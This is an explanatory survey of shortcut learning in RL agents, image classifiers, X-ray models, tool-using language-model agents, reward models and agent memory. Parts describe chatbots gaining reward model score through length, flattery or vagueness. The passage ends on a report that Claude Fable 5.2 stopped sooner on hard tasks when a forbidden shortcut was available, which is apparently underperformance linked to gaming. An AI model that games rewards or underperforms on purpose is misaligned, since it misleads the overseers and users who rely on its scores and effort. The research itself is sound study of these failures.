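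Their alternative uses **regret**, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

regret(π, level) = best return in the level − return of π in the level.

An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. A policy that always goes to the corner has the highest regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes come to make up more than 1% of its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, provided the agent can see the whole level.

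In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the agent to go to the cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training already succeeded at 1%.

The practical methods have to estimate regret, which caused trouble in the keys and chests task. One estimate used the agent's highest return so far in a level in place of the best possible return. Agents seldom do well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate made bad policies look nearly optimal. The most flexible adversary then did worse than choosing levels at random. With exact regret from a program that solved each maze, the same adversary succeeded in all three tasks even when the informative levels were very rare. If there were none, it could succeed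 only by editing other levels to create them. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in those unusual levels.

Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their program, ACE, compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures.

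| CoinRun policy | Information beyond the original training | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Script that goes right | No training | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | Unrewarded test levels | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | Unrewarded test levels and one choice | 71.70% |

The choice is a single bit of information, but it resolves the ambiguity in the training reward. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

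### Giving the policy only relevant features

If a designer already knows which inputs are misleading, the simplest remedy is to remove them. In the December 2025 survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues test this on the pole-balancing task CartPole, adding spurious features to the observation and varying the physics in three ways. Their algorithm, CausalPPO, is a version of PPO that ignores the spurious features by construction, and they report that it closes 99.8–100% of the performance gap.

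A policy can't respond to a number it never receives, so this result follows largely from the design. It confirms that the extra features caused the damage, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can find them, because the designer had already identified them, as with the masked dashboard in car B. De Haan and colleagues' search over causal graphs addressed the harder task of finding such features, but it required trial runs or questions to an expert.

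Describing a scene as a list of objects does not solve the problem either. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which reports the discovery of the Pong shortcut, studies agents that base their decisions on concepts a person can read. Someone who spots the opponent's paddle among those concepts can delete it. But as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, the paddle and the ball are just as correlated in a list of objects as in pixels. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given object lists coped well with changed colours but still failed on most gameplay changes.

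Deleting inputs would not have solved the CoinRun problem. Even if the policy received only the obstacles and the coin's position relative to the character, all of which matter to the task, the coin would always be to the right in training, and "move right" would still earn the full reward without using the coin's position. The keys are a different problem because they do cause the reward, by opening chests. A filter for causal relevance would keep them, and the agent could still collect too many.

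## Image classifiers that rely on the background or the hospital

The CoinRun tests could not show whether the agent's network represented the coin but ignored it, or never represented it properly. This is easier to determine for image classifiers, because one part of the network builds the features and another weighs them.

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the network learns its own features instead of using ones a designer chose. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last layer receives 2,048 features. If such a network relies on a shortcut, its earlier layers may have failed to learn the relevant feature, or they may have learned it but the last layer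 gives it too little weight. In the second case, refitting the last layer should be enough.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds to study this kind of failure (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

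| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report **worst-group accuracy**, the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Their test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that even the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy reliably.

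After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers it by less than half a point. The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but this accuracy did not carry over to new images.

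### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over networks: the largest of the groups' average losses.

The program gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step, it draws some examples from one group and computes their loss. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on these examples, making the size of the adjustment proportional to the group's new weight. Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and η is 0.1. A loss of 2 would raise the drawn group's weight to 0.289, while a loss of 0.1 would raise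 it only to 0.252. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence over the training until their loss falls.

Minimizing the worst group's loss did not work well at first. A large network can fit every training example, so every group's training loss approaches zero and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data.

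| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Until the fit is perfect | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The classifier was still less accurate on new images from small groups than on their training images. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty in place, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

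Group-robust training requires someone to identify the misleading cue and label every training image for it, though the labels need not be perfect. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Group-robust training still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

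### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network trained in the ordinary way had already learned the relevant features. They kept the rest of the network fixed and replaced its last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. To use more of the available data, they fitted the new layer ten times on different balanced selections and averaged the weights.

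| Data set and task | Misleading cue | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group-robust | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kind of bird | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, whether two sentences agree | Negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

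Refitting one layer did about as well as group-robust training of the whole network, except on MultiNLI. The new layer can only reweight existing features, so the ordinary networks must have contained much of the relevant information without using it. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on typical images.

Kirichenko and colleagues found similar evidence by testing a network on birds without backgrounds. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise birds almost as well as the second, even though it had never seen a waterbird on land.

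These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they trained on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that the choice of pretraining greatly affects the quality of the features. It also found that most of the advantage of group-robust training comes from better weights in the last layer rather than better features.

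Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, on collages like those in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each collage showed a digit, which was the misleading cue, above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the harder image nearly as well as a network trained on the harder images alone. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it entirely, but a new last layer could still classify the lower image well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing.

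The balanced data are essential to the method. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why refitting sometimes helps even when nobody has deliberately balanced the groups. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis, which was that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class together and that unseen images escape this effect. Refitting gave no advantage when the new data had the same group proportions as the training data, and a large one when the proportions were more even. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. The paper also notes that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so a difference of a point or two between methods on it may not mean much.

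### When the relevant feature is weak

Refitting recovers less in some of Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments. When the lower half of the collage was a photograph of a car or a truck and the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not classify the photograph well. They also tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images had raised it to 81.4%.

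Ordinary training can even damage a relevant feature that pretraining supplied. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compared how well a new last layer performs before and after ordinary training of the layers below it. The training helped when the relevant features were less noisy than the misleading ones and did harm when they were noisier. If the relevant feature is faint after training, the last layer must also amplify it, which makes refitting less accurate. Medical images could easily be among the harmful cases, because a disease may be hard to see while a hospital's marker is sharp. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied refitting to realistic medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

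A good worst-group score also depends on the makeup of each group staying the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smallest Waterbirds group in the test. Most methods then did noticeably worse, and one that had led on the original test lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy. Last-layer refitting also did much worse in a similar test with coloured digits.

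### Why the easier cue comes first

**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of a network to learn the easier of several predictive cues first. It can be seen in gradient descent on a model with two weights. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The easy cue equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the other 5%. The hard cue is always right but faint, with a value of 0.2y. The model's prediction is

a × easy cue + b × hard cue,

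and both weights start at zero. At each step, the program adds to each weight half the average of error × cue, where the error is the label minus the prediction. In the first step, a rises by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and b by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Since the hard cue is faint, its weight of 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the prediction. The table follows an example whose label is +1, so a positive prediction is correct.

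| Step | Size of the easy cue's contribution | Hard cue's contribution | Prediction if the cues agree | Prediction if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.78 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.94 | −0.28 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The classifier gets the typical examples right after one step, but it gets the exceptions wrong until step 167. By step 10, the easy cue has removed most of the error on typical examples, so the hard cue's contribution grows slowly. If the cues never conflicted, that contribution would stop growing at 0.04, although the hard cue could have classified every example correctly by itself.

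Sagawa and colleagues' networks fit this pattern at first. After one pass through the data, networks given ordinary training classified only 6.7% of the worst group correctly. Further training raised this to 60.0%, compared with nearly 100% in the table. A likely reason is that a large network, unlike the two-weight model, can memorise 56 exceptions, which removes the remaining training error without improving the relevant feature.

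The hard cue in the example is also part of the input, so refitting can always use it. In a network, the earlier layers have to learn to compute the cue, and the shortcut can prevent this, as in the small network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed. They point out that last-layer refitting depends on the network having learned both features, which had been assumed without theoretical justification.

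*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also found that the part of the output based on spurious features settles much faster than the part based on relevant ones, and proved this for early training in a simplified model. Some remedies use this difference in speed. Just Train Twice treats a first network's mistakes as likely exceptions to the spurious correlation and gives those examples more weight when training a second network. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and needed group labels only for tuning.

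A network can keep a shortcut even after it learns the relevant feature. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks kept a shortcut that was strongly correlated with the label even after extended training, whereas a weakly correlated one faded as they learned the relevant feature. Refitting the last layer helped by reducing the weight on neurons that carried the shortcut, relative to the other neurons.

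### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Hospital images can reveal where they come from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

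They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using nothing else about the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images.

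The score of 0.931 was therefore misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, and neither score was better than its result in Indiana. Much of the apparent drop at the new hospitals came from an inflated starting figure. Networks trained at a single site did lose accuracy in some cases. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, though neither single-site network did significantly worse in Indiana.

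To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
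| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the familiar sites. Its scores in Indiana were lower for all four uneven sets than for the even one. The exact size of that decline is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. However, the gap between familiar and new hospitals was statistically significant for every uneven set and absent for the even one.

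A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues showed reliance on these tokens only for the network that identified the hospital, though later papers, including Kirichenko and colleagues', describe the pneumonia network as relying on them. Most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital, so covering the tokens would not have hidden it.

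The problem can remain even when all the training data comes from a single hospital. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the scanner as a cue for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues learned of the different scanners only after inspecting the images.

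Models can find cues that predict almost anything. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees presumably don't show either habit, so the models must have used something else that varied with these habits.

If designers know which cue is misleading, they can train the network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for view position, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one.

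### Auditing the data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that checks a data set for such cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026. For every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, the tool estimates two quantities.

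**Utility** is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The tool measures it by mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Y | A) is what remains once the attribute is known. In Waterbirds, the uncertainty about the kind of bird is 0.78 bits, and knowing the background leaves 0.24, so the background is worth 0.54 bits. (G-AUDIT's own scores also correct for chance and for the number of categories, so they are on a different scale.)

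**Detectability** is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The tool trains a network to predict the attribute and measures the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If the disease changes the image, the tool does this separately for each label, so that an attribute doesn't seem visible only because the disease is. An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both measures.

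Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which had to be classified as malignant or benign. The year of the photograph had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, and the original height and width of the image had similar scores. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.112, while skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. It remained detectable even though the program had resized every image to the same dimensions.

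To estimate how much harm a cue of this strength could do, the researchers added an easily visible mark to the images and controlled how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the trained model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop approximates the worst case, since real cues are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely.

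G-AUDIT also worked on text and tables. In doctors' notes, clinical specialty was a stronger potential shortcut than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading was one of the most detectable cues. But G-AUDIT can only examine recorded attributes, so it would have missed Mount Sinai's scanners unless the records named them. A person also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease.

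### Current models and edited X-rays

Many medical systems now start from large pretrained models, whose features may carry shortcuts into every task built on them. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to the features of seven such models, including DINOv2, a general image model, and the medical models RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP. Three of the methods reported shortcuts even in artificial data that had none. On one collection of chest X-rays, three to five of the other ten methods detected the patient's sex in every model's features. On a second collection, tested with four models, two or three did. The findings for age and race were similar. These results show that the features contain this information, but not that a diagnosis depends on it.

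A more direct test is to change an image and see how the model responds, just as one could test the cloned driver by setting the brake light by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a healthy X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. Cooke and colleagues then checked whether adding one disease also raised a model's predictions for other diseases.

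Every existing model tested relied on shortcuts, including two large foundation models. Ark+ relied on them least, but adding a lung mass to an image still raised its predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points when the edit was meant to add a different condition. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the edits did not always add only the intended condition. For example, an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images for most other conditions.

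Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real NIH images and edited ones. It mostly did better than an existing model trained only on NIH images, including on outside collections, though the gains there were often small. For pneumonia in PadChest, one of the outside collections, AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.675. Ark+, which was trained on far more data, reached 0.877 on the same images despite its shortcuts. The new model also learned a misleading correlation from the edited images. Each edit added only one disease, and the model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

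## Language-model agents that choose tools by surface cues

A language-model agent calls tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter, by writing text, and each tool's output becomes part of the agent's next input. The choice of tool is therefore part of the agent's policy, and reinforcement learning can tie that choice to the wrong feature of a question. An X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's marker makes wrong diagnoses once the marker no longer correlates with the disease, but an agent that relies on an irrelevant cue can still answer correctly, because the cue may affect only the intermediate steps.

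### Tags on a thousand questions

To test this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) built a small training set of 500 factual questions, where a web search usually helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python usually helps. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three tags suggested searching: a made-up web index number, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search systems. Three others, such as the line that opens a Python script, suggested code.

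They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes eight attempts at each question. An attempt earns 1 if another language model judges its final answer correct, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same question, in its standard form by

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

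If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the choices in successful attempts, including tool calls, more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, so training does not penalize a needless search.

When the tag is on the factual questions, "search if the question is factual" and "search if the tag is there" earn the same reward. A tagged mathematics problem would separate the two rules, but the training set has none. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the trained agents on mathematics problems with and without the tag:

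effect of the tag = search rate with the tag − search rate on the same problems without it.

The researchers add the tag themselves, so this measures the effect of an intervention. They used new problems from DeepMath, the source of the training set, and school-level word problems from GSM8K, which the agents had not trained on.

| Tag on the factual questions in training | DeepMath searches, with and without tag | Effect in points | GSM8K searches, with and without tag | Effect in points |
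|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 22.6% and 2.7% | 19.9 | 40.1% and 0.9% | 39.2 |
| "Reference" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 7.7 | 21.3% and 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5% and 0.0% | 9.5 |

The tags had almost no effect on the original model or on agents trained without them, where the differences ranged from −0.3 to 1.8 points. The model therefore learned the link during training. The sizes of the effects are less certain because Yang and colleagues trained each agent only once.

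They also varied what share of the training examples with the answer-tag instruction were search questions. At 80%, the effect on DeepMath was still 11.7 points, about half of its full size. At 70%, it was zero. The drop suggests a threshold, though they tested only one tag, with one run at each level. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels seemed enough to remove most of the failures.

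### Why the final answers can look normal

With the web index tag, the search rate on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy went from 84.4% to 83.0%. Somebody who checked only the answers would have had little reason to look further. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer as a sum over tools:

P(correct | question) = Σ P(agent picks tool | question) × P(correct | question, tool).

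If the agent is as likely to be right with a useless search as without one, searching more often doesn't change its expected accuracy. The 1.4-point drop in accuracy is consistent with this. If the tag affected accuracy only through the additional searches, each one made a correct answer only about 1.4/0.392 ≈ 3.6 points less likely on average, because the agent could usually ignore what it found.

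Worst-group accuracy revealed the problem with the bird classifiers, but it might not reveal this rule, because it also counts only wrong answers. The search rate on tagged mathematics problems reveals the rule immediately. The rate on tagged factual questions doesn't, because searching is the right choice there anyway.

Accuracy did fall noticeably in one case, when the answer-tag instruction lowered it on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so the added searches could not explain the whole 11.8-point drop even if each one had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The instruction must also have lowered accuracy in some other way. On DeepMath, it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even for an agent that had trained without it.

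### Does an agent have to be good with a tool first?

The code tags had little effect. When Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematics problems in training and then to factual questions in the test, the rate of Python calls changed by −0.3 to 5.2 points. The largest increase came from the script's opening line, which raised Python use by 4.1 points even in an agent trained without tags.

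Their explanation is that shortcuts form only for tools the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They infer that the agent learned to search but did not learn to use Python.

The tags differed in meaning as well, so they also swapped them, putting the code tags on factual questions and the search tags on mathematics. The four combinations gave these effects on the two test sets used for each tool:

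| Tool that went with the tag in training | Tag suggests that tool | Tag suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search (accuracy rose) | 7.7 to 39.2 points | 0.0 to 3.5 points |
| Python (accuracy stayed flat) | −0.3 to 5.2 points | −1.2 to 2.2 points |

The top row shows that the tag's meaning matters a great deal. The agent learned the factual task in both cases, but it hardly connected a code tag with searching. Yang and colleagues attribute the 3.5-point difference to ordinary variation. They may be right, although the corresponding differences for agents trained without tags never exceeded 2.2 points in either direction. A tag's meaning probably acts like the availability of a visual cue. The original model did not search when it saw the web index number, but it may have needed only a small adjustment to start.

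The evidence for competence is much weaker. It comes from comparing a tool that accompanied rising accuracy with one that did not, but the two tools also differ in their tasks, tags and test questions, any of which could explain the gap between the two rows. Swapping the tags does not resolve this, because in the bottom right cell the agent had neither a matching tag nor progress on the task.

Flat accuracy also doesn't show that the agent failed to learn Python. It might have used Python well from the start, or solved most problems by reasoning in words and seldom called it. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the agent used Python on mathematics. If it rarely did, there were few Python calls for the tag to become associated with, and the agent would have lacked practice rather than skill.

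A better test would vary competence while keeping the tool and the tag the same. One could measure the web index tag's effect at several points in training and see whether it grows with accuracy on factual questions. One could also train the model on problems it can solve only by running code, so that it has to learn Python. If a code tag then produced needless Python calls on factual questions, that would support the competence explanation; if it didn't, that would count against it.

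### A penalty for unnecessary calls

The original reward never looks at the tool calls. Yang and colleagues added a judge, the language model GPT-5 Nano, which receives the question, the name of the tool and what the agent typed into it. The judge decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each call it considers unnecessary costs the agent half a point:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

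A correct answer now earns 0.5 if the agent made one needless search and nothing if it made two, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. Agents trained with this reward searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, and the tags changed that rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. In all six comparisons, accuracy on tagged problems was higher with the penalty than without it. On GSM8K with the web index tag, for example, accuracy was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it.

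This case was easy for the judge because it could reject every search on a mathematics problem without considering the details. Whether an agent needs a tool often depends on what it already knows. A competent model may remember a date that a smaller one has to look up, so a penalty based on what the competent model knows would teach the smaller one to guess. The judge's instructions also classify double-checking as unnecessary, which would be a poor rule for an agent that handles medical or financial questions.

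Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for mathematics. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well on that test, so the results don't show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

### Reward models that credit length or format

The judge is also a learned model, and models that provide rewards can have their own shortcuts. To train a chatbot, developers often collect pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and fit a **reward model** that gives each response a score. They usually predict people's choices from the difference between two scores, using the same formula that Brown and Young applied to pairs of objects in a maze.

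Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so length can predict which answers people choose without being what they value. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every hundred words. Padding one of two equally good answers with 200 words of filler would raise its score by one point and its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%. A chatbot trained on this score can raise its score by writing more. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on a reward model.

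In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with pairs of responses, one of them edited to exaggerate a single feature: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Models of human preference chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. The five features had a slightly negative average correlation with human choices in the training data (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

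Length and format sometimes matter. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a reader may want a longer explanation. A reward model goes wrong when it gives these features more weight than people do. A simple correlation between length and score would not show this, so the comparison with people is important.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on artificial pairs in which the worse response had the exaggerated feature. Adding a few levels with a moved coin served the same purpose for the CoinRun agent. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the models still disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases overall, down from 39.4%.

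### Misleading memories

An agent can also pick up a shortcut after training, through its memory. Many agents store records of past episodes and retrieve those that resemble the current task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines the effects of misleading associations in these records. Unlike a tag in a single question, a stored association remains available for later tasks. If the agent acts on the association, it may also store the resulting episode, which can then appear to support the association, much as a maze agent's habits shape its own training data.

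The first of the paper's three types is a recorded common cause. When a household agent has to heat something, the task type leads it to retrieve past episodes that mention a microwave and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved episode mentions one, even if the current task is to clean a plate. The second type is an unrecorded common cause, such as a user's unstated preference.

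The third type comes from the choice of what to store, and does not require a common cause. Suppose half of all episodes use a sound method and half, independently, are short, and the system stores every episode that is sound or short. All the long episodes in memory are then sound, but only half of the short ones are. An agent that learns from this memory could conclude that taking longer makes a method sound, although length and soundness were unrelated before the selection. Statisticians call this **collider bias**, because two separate causes meet in one effect, here the decision to store.

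To find such associations, the researchers drew a causal graph of each recorded episode, using the order of events to decide which way the arrows could run. They then looked for correlated pairs of variables with no chain of arrows leading from one to the other. They identified hidden common causes largely by elimination, so some of these pairs may be correlated by chance, though they also ran further statistical checks.

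The tests were built from four existing benchmarks and run on four memory systems with three language models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The last three columns give the share of cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the misleading association.

| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Recorded common cause | Hidden common cause | Selective storage |
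|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved accuracy on the original tasks but also made the agent follow misleading associations more often. The contrast with the first row is partly due to the design, since an agent without memory cannot retrieve a misleading record. The differences among the memory systems are more informative. AriGraph was the most accurate and the most easily misled, which fits the paper's argument that a system good at finding relevant records will also be good at finding misleading ones. But A-Mem was both more accurate and less easily misled than Mem0 and G-Memory, so a memory system can improve accuracy more without misleading the agent more.

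A single misleading record could also make several later decisions less accurate, though the agent sometimes partly recovered. The proposed remedy, CAMEL, therefore acts both when records are stored and when they are retrieved. Many memory systems represent each record as a list of numbers and retrieve the records whose numbers are closest to those of the current task. Before storing a record, CAMEL subtracts the part of its list that comes from the shared context, such as what is typical of heating tasks, and keeps what is specific to the episode. At retrieval, it slightly changes the representation in directions that should not matter, and ranks a record lower if its relevance depends on those directions.

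The paper reports that CAMEL reduced reliance on all three types of association while preserving or improving performance on ordinary tasks, without retraining the language model or calling it more often. The method depends on separating context from content correctly. If the context is a good reason for an action, as the heating task is for using the microwave, the agent still has to get that information from the task description.

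### Claude Fable 5.2 and the forbidden shortcut

Yang and colleagues controlled their agent's training, so they could trace its behaviour to the tag. Outside researchers testing a finished commercial model can vary only the situations they put it in. Goodhart Labs, a group that tests agents for cheating, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stopped sooner on some hard tasks when a forbidden shortcut was available.

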